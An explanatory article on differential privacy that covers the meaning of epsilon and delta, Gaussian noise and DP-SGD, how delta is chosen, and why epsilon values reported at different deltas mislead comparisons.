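# Reporting differential privacy by epsilon at a fixed delta: how the numbers are misread and what the choice of delta can hide

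## Differential privacy and the convention of reporting epsilon at a fixed delta

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for limiting what published statistics about a group of people, or a model trained on their data, can reveal about any one of them. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006, and the US Census Bureau, Google and Apple have since used it. *Differential Privacy*, a primer for non-technical readers (Nissim, Steinke and colleagues, 2018), describes it as a criterion that many tools can meet. Two numbers, epsilon (ε) and delta (δ), measure how strictly a tool meets it. People who publish a guarantee usually set δ to a very small value and report ε as the strength of the protection.

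Differential privacy was a response to the failures of an older method, deleting names and other obvious identifiers. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney matched de-identified Massachusetts medical records against public voter lists by sex, postcode and date of birth, and identified the records of the state's governor, William Weld. Near and Darais (2023) describe the case in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that a final version replaced in 2025. They also cite Sweeney's later finding that those three facts single out 87% of the US population. Deleting identifiers works only if someone correctly guesses in advance which facts an outsider will have. Differential privacy does not require this guess, because it limits the influence of a person's entire record on the output.

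### A noisy count

Suppose a clinic publishes the exact number of its patients who have a certain diagnosis, which is 100. An attacker who knows the diagnosis of every patient but one can work out the last by subtraction. Even without knowing the others, an attacker can learn a new patient's diagnosis by comparing two exact counts published a week apart, if that patient is the only change between them.

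The remedy is to add a random number to the count before publishing it. The clinic might then publish 98.7, or 101.4. An attacker who sees 101.4 cannot tell whether the true count was 100 and the noise 1.4, or the count was 101 and the noise 0.4. The second is somewhat more likely because small noise is more common than large noise, and the strength of the privacy protection depends on how much more likely it is.

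Laplace noise has a density that peaks sharply at zero and falls exponentially on either side. At scale 1, the density falls by a factor of e, about 2.72, for each unit of distance from the peak. The published value is the true count plus this noise, so one patient more or less shifts the peak by one unit. Any published value, however extreme, is therefore at most 2.72 times as likely under a true count of 101 as under a true count of 100. At scale 10 the limit falls to e^0.1, about 1.11, but the typical error rises from 1.4 patients to 14. The exponent in these limits is ε, which is 1 at scale 1 and 0.1 at scale 10.

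The general definition is one line:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In words, the probability that M, run on D, gives an output in S is at most e^ε times the probability that M, run on D′, gives an output in S, plus δ. M is the *mechanism*, the randomised procedure that turns a dataset into an output; here, it counts and adds noise. D and D′ are *neighbouring datasets*, which differ in one person's data (or in one unit of whatever else the guarantee protects). S is any set of outputs that might interest an attacker, such as "the published count is above 101". The factor e^ε limits how much one person's data can multiply the probability of an output in S, and δ is a small extra allowance.

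The inequality must hold for every neighbouring pair, in both directions, and for every S. Differential privacy is therefore a property of the procedure on all possible datasets, and nobody can check it from one published table. The definition is called *pure* differential privacy when δ is zero and *approximate* differential privacy when δ is positive. Loosely, δ is the amount of probability to which the ε limit need not apply. A positive δ permits a catastrophic failure, an output that exposes someone's data with certainty, though many mechanisms with a positive δ have no such output.

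### What counts as one unit, and what happens with several releases

The phrase "differ in one person's data" leaves the choice of *privacy unit* implicit. The privacy unit is the thing whose presence or absence separates D from D′. It can be a person, a single record, a device, or one person's data for a day. Near and Darais give the example of a coffee stand that sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in a month, 610 of them to one customer. If the unit is a single purchase, the guarantee hides whether that customer bought one latte more or less. It does not directly protect against an attacker who wants to know whether the customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200, because those two datasets are neighbours when the unit is a person but not when it is a purchase.

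A guarantee for a small unit can be converted into one for a larger unit, but it becomes much weaker. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practitioners' guide to private machine learning, gives the example of a model with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ per training example, where each user contributed at most 20 examples. The standard conversion gives ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ per user. Since e^40 is more than 10¹⁷, the converted guarantee guarantees almost nothing. A reader who assumes that ε = 2 applies to each user will think the proven protection is far stronger than it is.

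Definitions also differ in how one record may change between D and D′. Most often D′ is D with a record added or removed, but some authors let one record be swapped for any other. In a sum of numbers between −1 and 1, removing a record changes the total by at most 1, while swapping a −1 for a 1 changes it by 2. Ponomareva and colleagues consider the swapping definition about twice as strong at the same ε, so a reader who compares the two ε values directly will underrate the swapping guarantee.

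*Composition* is the accumulation of privacy loss over several releases from the same data. If the clinic publishes two counts with independent noise, the probability of seeing a given pair of values is the product of two probabilities. Each can change by a factor of at most e^ε, so the product can change by a factor of at most e^(2ε). Ten releases at ε = 0.1 together satisfy ε = 1, and in the approximate version the δs also add up. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares this accounting to dividing a sum of money among the parts of a system, hence the common phrase "privacy budget". The simple sum is always a valid upper bound on the privacy loss, but it often overstates it. Later computation on an output cannot weaken the guarantee as long as it does not use the original data.

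### What epsilon means when delta is zero

Pure differential privacy limits how much an attacker can learn about whether a target is in a dataset, even if the attacker knows the rest of the dataset. By Bayes' rule, the attacker's odds that the target is present, after seeing the output, equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the output's probability with the target to its probability without the target. That ratio is at most e^ε, so an attacker who starts at even odds can reach a probability of at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) that the target is present.

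| ε | Largest change in odds (e^ε) | Ceiling from a 50% suspicion | Ceiling from 10% | Ceiling from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 10.9% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% | 23% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88% | 45% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 94% | 60% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.7% | 97% |

The scale is exponential, which is easy to miss because ε looks like a score out of ten. Going from ε = 1 to ε = 2 weakens the guarantee somewhat, but going from 2 to 8 raises the upper limit on an attacker's confidence from strong suspicion to near certainty.

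Some mechanisms do reach the ceiling. *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, a post on the blog Ted is writing things, describes an old survey method for embarrassing questions. Each respondent flips a coin and tells the truth on heads. On tails, they flip again and answer "yes" or "no" according to the second flip. If the question is about drug use, a user says "yes" 75% of the time and a non-user 25% of the time. The ratio is 3, so ε is about 1.1, and a "yes" raises the probability of drug use from 50% to exactly 75% for an interviewer with no prior view. For other mechanisms, an attacker will hardly ever see the worst output, so the table makes protection look weaker than it usually is.

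The table leaves out inferences about a person that do not depend on that person's data. In another of Near and Darais's examples, a differentially private study finds that most people named Joe like pumpkin spice lattes. Anyone can then infer that a particular Joe likes them, whether or not he took part in the study.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how small ε should be. Near and Darais report a consensus that ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases, with much less certainty about larger values. Ponomareva and colleagues note that designers of ordinary database queries usually stay below 1, while in deep learning the usual limit is 10. At ε = 10, the pure definition's worst-case bound allows an attacker's confidence to rise from 50% to as much as 99.995%. Justifying such values therefore requires something beyond that bound, either other knowledge about the mechanism or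 evidence from actual attacks.

### The guarantee as a limit on a test

An equivalent reading does not involve prior beliefs. In a *membership inference attack*, someone looks at the output and declares a given record "in" or "out". The *false positive rate* is how often the attack declares "in" when the record was out, and the *true positive rate* is how often it does so when the record was in. The two rates are equal for an attack that guesses at random, and a useful attack has a true positive rate well above its false positive rate.

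Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, state the limits that pure differential privacy places on every such attack:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate

true positive rate ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − false positive rate)

Requiring these two lines to hold for every neighbouring pair and every attack is equivalent to the definition. At ε = 1, an attack that wrongly accuses 1% of outsiders can catch at most 2.7% of members. That limit rises to 7.4% at ε = 2 and 99.3% at ε = 5. A positive δ loosens both lines. The first becomes e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ, so an attack that never makes a false accusation can still catch up to a share δ of members. *An information theorist’s tour of differential privacy* (2025) states the same limits in radar terms, with false alarms and missed detections.

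The *trade-off curve* plots, for each false positive rate, the lowest miss rate (one minus the true positive rate) that any attack can reach. A higher curve means more privacy. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) bases its definition of privacy on this curve, on the grounds that it fully characterises how hard the two datasets are to tell apart. A single (ε, δ) pair gives only a lower bound on the curve, made of straight segments. The real curve may touch this bound at one point and be far above it elsewhere.

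### Gaussian noise

Most large applications use the *Gaussian mechanism*, which adds normally distributed noise rather than Laplace noise. The amount of noise required depends on the statistic's *sensitivity*, written Δ, which is the most that one unit's data can change the statistic.

For a single count, Gaussian noise is less accurate than Laplace noise. Ponomareva and colleagues give the classical formula for its standard deviation, Δ × √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, which is valid for ε below 1. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵ the standard deviation is 9.7 patients, against 2.8 for Laplace noise at the same ε. Gaussian noise becomes the better choice if the clinic publishes 100 counts and one patient may appear in all of them. Laplace noise must then be scaled to the sum of the changes, which is 100, while Gaussian noise is scaled to their straight-line distance, which is √100, or 10. The standard deviation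 per count is 283 for Laplace and 97 for Gaussian. A neural network has millions of parameters in place of the 100 counts, so Gaussian noise is the clear choice there.

The Gaussian mechanism, however, satisfies no finite ε at δ = 0. In the earlier example of a single count, the noise has standard deviation 1 and the true value is either 100 or 101. The tails of the normal distribution thin out increasingly fast, so the ratio between the two densities keeps growing as the output moves away from both values. A published value of 105 favours 101 over 100 by 90 to 1, and a value of 110 favours it by more than 13,000 to 1. For any finite ε, some outputs exceed the permitted ratio. Yet a clinic with 101 such patients would publish 105 or more only about three times in 100,000, and 110 or more practically never. Because the outputs that break the guarantee are so rare, a small δ is enough to cover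 them.

The testing view avoids this awkwardness. Attacking the Gaussian mechanism amounts to distinguishing two normal distributions with unit variance whose means differ by μ = Δ/σ, the sensitivity divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The value of μ determines the entire trade-off curve. For the count with σ = 1, μ is 1, and the best possible attack identifies 9.2% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, and 39% at a false positive rate of 10%. A mechanism satisfies *μ-Gaussian differential privacy* if, at every false positive rate, attacking it is at least as hard as distinguishing two unit-variance normal distributions whose means differ by μ.

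### DP-SGD and zCDP

The standard way to train a neural network with differential privacy is *DP-SGD* (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction to move the model's parameters to reduce its error on the batch), and takes a small step in that direction. DP-SGD computes a separate gradient for each example and clips it, which means shortening it if it exceeds a set length. It then combines the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise, and uses the result to update the parameters. Without clipping, one unusual example could change the model by an arbitrarily large amount, and no finite amount of noise would be enough to hide its effect. Each step is a Gaussian mechanism applied to a random sample of the data, and a training run composes thousands of these steps.

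The reported ε depends heavily on how the privacy loss is added up across training steps. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), which set the pattern for the field, considers training with batches of 1% of the data, a noise level of 4 and 400 passes through the dataset, which makes 40,000 steps. With δ at 10⁻⁵, the best general composition theorem of the time gave ε = 24.22, while the paper's own method, the moments accountant, gave 2.55. The noise and the data were the same in both cases, but the older method made the training look far less private than it was. Any published ε is likewise an upper bound that someone may later improve.

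*Zero-concentrated differential privacy*, or zCDP, was designed for this kind of accumulation. Every output has a *privacy loss*, the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities under the two neighbouring datasets. Pure differential privacy caps that loss at ε for every output. zCDP instead caps a family of averages over the outputs. It requires the Rényi divergence of order λ to be at most ρλ for every λ above 1. This divergence measures the distance between distributions and gives large losses more weight as λ grows. Canonne (2021) explains in *What is δ, and what δifference does it make?* that this cap roughly forces the probability of a large loss to fall as fast as the tail of a normal distribution. This version comes from *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016). For the Gaussian mechanism, ρ is Δ²/(2σ²), or μ²/2, and the ρs of successive releases add up. The US Census Bureau tracked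 privacy loss for the 2020 Census in ρ.

### How the convention arose

An author who uses Gaussian noise therefore has no ε to report until someone has chosen δ. Near and Darais describe the analyst as choosing δ, often 10⁻⁵, and then calculating ε. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* fixed δ at 10⁻⁵ for its image-recognition experiments and computed ε from the noise and the length of training. Other analysts set δ according to the size of the dataset, or make it far smaller.

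Authors could have quoted ρ or μ, but as Terada and colleagues observe, neither is on the scale of ε, which existing advice and earlier results use. Converting everything to approximate differential privacy gives a common format, and NIST's draft recommends conversion for that purpose, so long as the δs match and the original parameters are reported alongside. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) also gives a practical reason why the field kept reporting a single (ε, δ) pair. A mechanism satisfies a whole continuum of such pairs, called its privacy profile, and printing the full profile is impractical.

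The clinic's count shows how a single pair of ε and δ can misrepresent the protection. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 and δ set to 10⁻⁵, the clinic would report an ε of about 4.4. A reader with only that pair would have to allow for an attack that catches about 80% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, when the true limit is 9.2%. The pair makes the protection look much weaker than it is. If the clinic had set δ to 0.01, it could have reported an ε of about 2.3 for the same noise, and a reader who looked only at ε would have thought the data safer.

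Two questions remain about an ε reported at a fixed δ. The first is how people interpret it, from members of the public to the engineers and officials who set the limits. The second is what the fixed δ hides, both about the rare failures it allows and about the attacks that the mechanism rules out even though the (ε, δ) pair does not show this.

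## What a given delta allows, and how it is chosen

Suppose a procedure goes through a clinic's records one at a time and publishes each in full, including name and diagnosis, with probability δ. Nobody would call this private, but it satisfies approximate differential privacy with ε = 0, the best possible value.

To prove this, let D and D′ differ in one patient's record, and use the same random draws for all the other patients. The two outputs are identical unless the draw for that patient comes up "publish", which happens with probability δ. The probability of any set of outputs therefore differs between D and D′ by at most δ. This satisfies the definition with ε = 0, so the procedure would seem perfectly private to anyone who judged it by ε alone.

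With n records, the procedure exposes nδ of them on average, and it exposes at least one with probability 1 − (1 − δ)^n, which is close to 1 − e^(−nδ). The table gives some examples. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are standard collections of labelled pictures for training image-recognition models.

| Dataset | Records (n) | δ | Expected number exposed (nδ) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient register | 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 99.995% |
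| ImageNet | about 1.28 million | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | about 1 | 64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 | 39% |
| Patient register | 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.001 | 0.1% |

The figures in the table show what ε and δ together permit, and they make the protection from training a model on the pictures with DP-SGD look much weaker than it is. DP-SGD publishes no records, and because it adds Gaussian noise at every step, none of its outputs can prove that a given picture was in the training data.

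The average nδ also doesn't show how the exposures cluster. *Almost differential privacy*, a post by the blogger Ted, describes a procedure that returns the number 42 with probability 1 − δ and the entire database with probability δ. It too satisfies ε = 0 at the same δ and exposes nδ records on average. But for a million people and δ = 10⁻⁵, the first procedure almost certainly exposes about ten of them, while Ted's exposes all one million in about one of every 100,000 runs.

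### Rules for choosing delta

The usual advice is to make δ much smaller than 1/n. Ponomareva and colleagues derive it from a worst case in which each record has its own output that appears with probability δ if the record is present and never if it is absent. An attacker can then expect to confirm the presence of δn records, and the rule keeps that number well below one.

Setting δ to 1/n does not prevent the disclosure of whole records. A procedure that publishes one record, drawn at random, satisfies ε = 0 and δ = 1/n when neighbouring datasets differ by a swap, yet it exposes someone every time it runs. An attack on any particular person still looks weak, because it succeeds in only one of n runs on average. De Fondeville (2026) warns in *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* that for a similar sampling procedure, the curve of true against false positive rates can lie close to that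 of random guessing, even though the procedure discloses records outright.

Gomez and colleagues mention two more specific conventions. One makes δ "cryptographically small", comparable to the chance of guessing an encryption key. The other sets δ to 1/n^c for some c above 1, and the choice of c matters a good deal. With a million records, c = 1.1 gives a δ of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, and the record-publishing procedure still has a 22% chance of exposing someone. With c = 1.5, δ is 10⁻⁹ and the chance falls to 0.1%.

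Looser values of δ persist partly out of habit. The customary 10⁻⁵ does not depend on n, so it is half of 1/n for CIFAR-10 but ten times 1/n for a million patients. Looser values also persist because they give a smaller ε for the same noise. Terada and colleagues point out that no absolute criterion settles which δ is negligible, so whoever reports the guarantee can choose δ to make ε look better. Two of the experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) saw disclosure of δ as a safeguard against misleading deployments.

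A publisher who holds ε fixed can also add less noise by choosing a larger δ, but with Gaussian noise the reduction is modest. By the classical formula, a single count at ε = 0.5 needs noise with a standard deviation of 14.9 at δ = 10⁻¹² and 9.7 at δ = 10⁻⁵, so making δ ten million times larger reduces the noise by only about a third.

Ted defends accepting a tiny δ by comparing it with risks that people already tolerate. The lifetime chance of being struck by lightning is around 10⁻⁴, and the chance that a cosmic ray flips a given bit of computer memory within a year is about 10⁻⁶. Software bugs and break-ins also threaten the data, whatever the choice of δ. The comparison works for one person deciding whether to take part, but a publisher with a million people's data is responsible for the total risk, so Ted also recommends keeping nδ small.

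An analyst can also easily use the wrong n. Suppose a shop has 10,000 customers with 100 purchases each, and the privacy unit is a single purchase. A δ of 10⁻⁷ looks strict for one purchase among a million, but the δ that applies to a customer with 100 purchases may be enormously larger.

### How delta grows

Over several releases, the δs add up along with the εs. This sum is almost exact for the record-publishing procedure, since a patient who faces a one-in-a-million risk every day for a year faces a total risk of about 365 in a million. In a population of a million, a daily δ of 10⁻⁶ permits about 365 exposures in a year. A publisher who quotes only the daily figure makes the protection over the year look stronger than it is. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a doctoral thesis on putting differential privacy into practice, gives Google's Community Mobility Reports as an example of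 a release whose privacy unit is one user's data for one day. If such a series has no end date, nobody can state a hard limit on a user's total privacy loss.

Growth over several records of the same person is much faster. Suppose a patient has two records, and the guarantee covers one. Going from the dataset with both records to the dataset with neither takes two steps. The first step multiplies the probability of an output by at most e^ε and adds δ. The second step does the same to the result, so it multiplies the first δ by e^ε as well:

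Pr[both records] ≤ e^ε × (e^ε × Pr[neither] + δ) + δ = e^(2ε) × Pr[neither] + (1 + e^ε) × δ

When a guarantee for one record is extended to k records, ε is multiplied by k and δ by 1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε), a geometric sum that *The Cost of Privacy* (2019) writes as (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). The factor for δ is k when ε is zero, but it is 2,982 when ε is 8 and k is 2. A guarantee of ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for one record therefore becomes ε = 16 and δ ≈ 0.03 for two. For three records the formula gives a δ of about 89, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1.

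The same arithmetic applies when the definition of neighbours changes. *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025) defines neighbours by the addition or removal of one person's data, and treats replacement as two changes, one removal and one addition. The general conversion from an add-or-remove guarantee to a replacement guarantee therefore also takes ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵ to ε = 16 and δ ≈ 0.03, even if everyone has only one record.

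Because this bound has to cover every mechanism that satisfies the original pair, it is far too pessimistic for many of them. If the pair ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵ describes a single addition of Gaussian noise, a second record can at most double the distance between the two normal distributions that an attacker has to tell apart. Direct calculation gives δ of about 0.0004 at ε = 16, roughly one seventieth of the general bound.

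Either conversion needs a known k. *Training Differentially Private Ad Prediction Models with Semi-Sensitive Features* (2024) obtains one by keeping at most k examples from each user and discarding the rest before training. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes a different approach, which Facebook used for a dataset on shared web links. Facebook protected single actions, such as one user viewing one post, and chose the parameters so that 99% of users would have a stated level of protection for all their actions together, while the most active 1% have less. The thesis also notes that adding inactive users to such a dataset would lower the activity level needed to be in the top 1%, and so weaken the protection for everyone else.

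### Why Gaussian noise does not fail catastrophically

Ponomareva and colleagues distinguish catastrophic failure from graceful failure, in which the ε bound fails but a somewhat looser one holds. A mechanism that satisfies ε = 1 with a small δ, and also satisfies ε = 2 with δ = 0, can only fail gracefully.

The *privacy loss random variable* makes the difference precise. The privacy loss of an output is the log of the ratio of its probability under D to its probability under D′. The loss is a random variable when the output is drawn by running the mechanism on D, and its distribution describes how often the mechanism reveals a little, a lot or everything.

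With Laplace noise of scale 1 on a count, the privacy loss never exceeds 1. The loss is distributed very differently when a mechanism releases m records drawn at random from n, a case that Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022) work out in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*. The loss is zero with probability (n − m)/n, when the target's record is not released, and infinite with probability m/n, when the record is released and the output could not have come from D′.

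With Gaussian noise on a count, the loss is finite for every output and normally distributed, with mean 1/(2σ²) and variance 1/σ². For the clinic's count with σ = 1, which has an ε of about 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, the loss exceeds 4.4 in about 5 runs out of 100,000. Larger losses quickly become rarer. The loss exceeds 6 in about 2 runs out of 100 million, and 8.8 in less than one run out of 10¹⁶.

Graceful failure can still be harmful, because at ε = 8 even a privacy loss within the bound can leave an attacker nearly certain. Gaussian noise rules out only outputs that would make the attacker fully certain regardless of what they believed before.

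The full list of ε and δ pairs that a mechanism satisfies shows whether catastrophic failure is possible. As Kifer and colleagues explain, if δ can be brought arbitrarily close to zero by accepting a larger ε, then no output has infinite loss. The Gaussian mechanism meets this condition, but for the record-publishing procedure δ does not fall, however large ε becomes. A single pair is only one point on the list, so it cannot show which case applies. Terada and colleagues count this as a drawback of conversion, because a guarantee stated in ρ or μ excludes catastrophic failure, but a reader who receives only the converted pair cannot know that.

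### What delta measures

People often explain ε and δ by saying that the ε guarantee holds except with probability δ. De Fondeville describes it that way, and so does the main text of *What is δ, and what δifference does it make?*, though a footnote there corrects it. A mechanism does satisfy the definition if its privacy loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ, but it can also satisfy the definition when that probability is greater than δ.

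Ted, in *The privacy loss random variable*, gives a numerical example with Gaussian noise of variance 3 on a count and ε set to ln 3, about 1.1. The loss exceeds ε about 5.4% of the time, yet the mechanism satisfies the definition with a δ of only 0.011. The gap arises because the definition weights each excess by its severity. In a formula, the smallest valid δ is

δ = average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε − L))

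where L is the privacy loss and the average is over the mechanism's outputs, for the worst pair of neighbouring datasets. An output whose loss barely exceeds ε adds almost nothing to δ, while an output with infinite loss adds its whole probability.

The loose reading can therefore overstate or understate the protection. Someone who takes δ as the chance that the loss exceeds ε will think the protection is stronger than it is. In the clinic's case, that chance is about five times δ. Reading δ as the chance of total exposure understates the protection of a Gaussian mechanism, for which that chance is zero.

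Saeidian, Pinzón and Palamidessi (2026), in *Information Leakage Envelopes*, call the common reading misleading, because the smallest valid δ is only a lower bound on the worst-case probability that the loss exceeds ε. They also state that, under an (ε, δ) guarantee, the loss exceeds 2ε with probability at most δ/(1 − e^(−ε)). At ε = 1, a loss above 2 therefore has probability at most 1.6 × δ. The factor of 1.6 hardly matters, but the doubling of ε does, because it squares the limit on the attacker's odds. Kifer and colleagues give a second valid statement, that δ is an upper bound on the probability of infinite loss.

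Probabilistic differential privacy defines δ as the chance that the loss exceeds ε. This definition is simpler than that of approximate differential privacy, but it has a flaw, which is that discarding part of the output can raise that chance. Kifer and colleagues illustrate this with repeated randomised response, the coin-flipping survey method in which a drug user answers "yes" 75% of the time and a non-user 25%. Suppose a user answers twice, with fresh coins each time. Two yeses give a loss of 2.2, one yes and one no give a loss of 0, and two noes give a loss of −2.2. The loss exceeds 0.5 only after two yeses, which happens 56% of the time. If we delete the second answer, a single yes gives a loss of 1.1, so the chance of a loss above 0.5 rises to 75%. Approximate differential privacy does not have this flaw, but its δ is harder to put into words.

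### Methods in which delta is a real chance of failure

Some methods can fail outright, as the blunt reading of δ suggests. Leaky randomised response, which theorists use as a worst case, releases each respondent's true answer, marked as true, with probability δ, and otherwise follows the coin-flipping method. In propose-test-release, an analyst proposes a low value for the sensitivity of a statistic, runs a noisy test of whether the dataset is safely within it, and releases the statistic with little noise if the test passes. The test occasionally passes a dataset that it should have rejected, and then the noise added to the statistic is too small to protect the people in the dataset.

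Thresholding is a practical method with the same property. Ted explains it with a free-text survey of favourite colours in which exactly one respondent types "ultramarine". Adding Laplace noise of scale 1/ln 3 to every count hides whether green has 10 votes or 11, at an ε of about 1.1. But it cannot hide that the table has an ultramarine row, which would not exist without that respondent. A clinic that tabulated free-text diagnoses would have the same problem with a disease that only one patient had.

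The remedy is to drop every row whose noisy count falls below a threshold, say 5. The true count for ultramarine is 1, so its row is kept only if the noise is 4 or more. With this noise, the probability of that is ½ × 3⁻⁴, or about 0.6%, which is δ. If the row appears, an attacker comparing the two possible datasets knows for certain which is real, and the privacy loss is infinite. In all other cases the loss stays within ε, so δ here is exactly the probability that the ε bound fails.

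Raising the threshold by one divides δ by three. At a threshold of 15, δ is about 10⁻⁷, so even if each of a million people had typed a unique answer, the expected number of exposures would be about 0.1. But the published table then leaves out most colours with fewer than about 15 votes.

In most surveys nδ overstates the risk, because only answers that a single person gave can be exposed in this way. If a million respondents include 2,000 with a unique answer, a threshold of 5 exposes about 12 of them, while nδ is about 6,000. For reasons like this, *Lowering the cost of anonymization* argues that the choice of δ should depend on the mechanism. The paper recommends an extremely small δ wherever a failure would be catastrophic and allows a larger one for Gaussian noise. For thresholding, it suggests that an analyst could set δ from a rough estimate of the number of unique answers. This is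 more sensible than using one rule for every case, but readers then cannot judge a published δ without knowing the mechanism.

### Whether the definition is "nonsensical"

In *Big Data, Differential Privacy and National Statistical Organisations*, a paper written at the Australian Bureau of Statistics, Bailie (2020) calls the approximate definition of differential privacy "nonsensical" because two mechanisms that obviously disclose records satisfy it. The first publishes δn of the dataset's n records, chosen at random. The second publishes the whole dataset with probability δ and otherwise runs a mechanism that satisfies pure differential privacy.

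Both examples are correct. The first matters little once δ is well below 1/n, because δn is then less than one record. The second applies at every positive δ. Even at δ = 10⁻¹², the definition permits a mechanism with a one-in-a-trillion chance of publishing everything. That chance is smaller than most other risks to the data, but no statistical office would knowingly build such a mechanism.

Kifer and colleagues, most of them at the US Census Bureau, answer that most mechanisms in use cannot have infinite privacy loss, so the catastrophic reading of δ is irrelevant to them. This defends the mechanisms but does not address Bailie's complaint, which is about the definition. The two sides are closer on the definition than the word "nonsensical" suggests. Kifer and colleagues write that δ appears to have been chosen for mathematical convenience and propose a replacement that is easier to explain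 to policymakers.

The objection therefore holds when a publisher releases only ε and δ, since a reader cannot rule out either of Bailie's mechanisms from those two numbers. The publisher can answer it by also showing that the noise is Gaussian, or by stating the guarantee in ρ or μ, because either step rules out the infinite loss that both mechanisms can produce. Even when only ε and δ are released, "nonsensical" is too strong, because a δ of 10⁻¹² still limits each person's risk of certain exposure to one in a trillion.

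## Why epsilon values at different deltas cannot be compared

A published ε and δ are one pair from a mechanism's *privacy profile*, the full set of (ε, δ) pairs that it satisfies. Gaussian noise has no finite ε at δ = 0, which, according to *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024), motivated the approximate definition. Two publishers who choose different δs for the same mechanism will report different εs for identical protection.

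The whole profile depends only on μ, the sensitivity divided by the standard deviation of the noise:

δ(ε) = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The formula follows from the definition, which has to hold for every set S of outputs. The set that requires the largest δ contains every output whose privacy loss exceeds ε, because including those outputs raises the required δ, while including any other output lowers it or leaves it unchanged. The first Φ is the probability of that set when the target's record is in the data, and the second is its probability when the record is out. The smallest valid δ is the first probability minus e^ε times the second.

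For the clinic's count with noise of standard deviation 1, μ is 1. At ε = 4.4, the first probability is 4.8 in 100,000 and the second is 4.8 in 10 million. Multiplying the second by e^4.4, which is about 81, gives 3.9 in 100,000. The difference is 0.9 in 100,000, so δ is roughly 10⁻⁵.

### One mechanism, many epsilons

*On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) tabulates the profile for several values of μ. Three are enough to show the pattern.

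| δ | ε when μ = 0.5 | ε when μ = 1 | ε when μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 | 4.4 | 10 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 | 4.9 | 11 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 | 5.3 | 12 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 2.7 | 5.8 | 13 |

Each column describes one mechanism. The clinic, whose count is in the middle column, could truthfully report an ε of 4.4, 4.9, 5.3 or 5.8, depending on the δ it chose, without changing the noise. A reader who takes e^ε as the largest factor by which an attacker's odds can change would get about 81 from the lowest value and about 330 from the highest.

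No standard correction converts an ε from one δ to another, because the change in ε depends on μ. Making δ a thousand times smaller adds 0.7 to ε when μ is 0.5, 1.4 when μ is 1, and 3 when μ is 2. The conversion requires solving the formula for μ and then solving it again for ε at the new δ, which works only if the noise is Gaussian. Defensible values of δ also span a wide range. For a count with Gaussian noise of variance 2, Terada and colleagues calculate an ε of 3.31 at δ = 10⁻⁶ and 5.43 at δ = 10⁻¹⁴.

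Even at a fixed δ, ε can depend on how it is calculated. The classical formula for Gaussian noise gives an upper bound on the noise needed, and Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, showed that an exact calculation reduces the noise variance by at least a third. For a single count at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the classical formula gives a standard deviation of 9.7, while the exact calculation gives 7.0. A clinic that had already added the larger amount could report ε = 0.5 by the classical formula or ε = 0.35 by the exact calculation, so the classical figure would understate its protection.

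### How an epsilon of 8 can be more private than an epsilon of 6

A Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, even though its ε is larger. In a conversion table by Gomez and colleagues, the first has μ = 1.26 and the second has μ = 1.31. A smaller μ lowers the best true positive rate an attacker can achieve at every false positive rate, so the first mechanism gives better protection against every possible attack.

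Comparing both mechanisms at the same δ confirms the order. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the first has an ε of 6.0 and the second about 5.7. At δ = 10⁻⁹, the first has an ε of about 8.3 and the second 8.0.

Despite the reversal, the two mechanisms offer nearly the same protection in practice. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best attack identifies 15.5% of members under the first mechanism and 14.3% under the second. A reader of the published figures would expect a large difference in the other direction, since e^8 is more than seven times e^6.

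Mismatched δs arise easily because the usual advice ties δ to the number of records. For example, 10⁻⁵ suits a dataset of 50,000 pictures, and 10⁻⁹ suits a dataset of several hundred million people. Ranking the two resulting systems by ε penalises the one with more records for its stricter δ.

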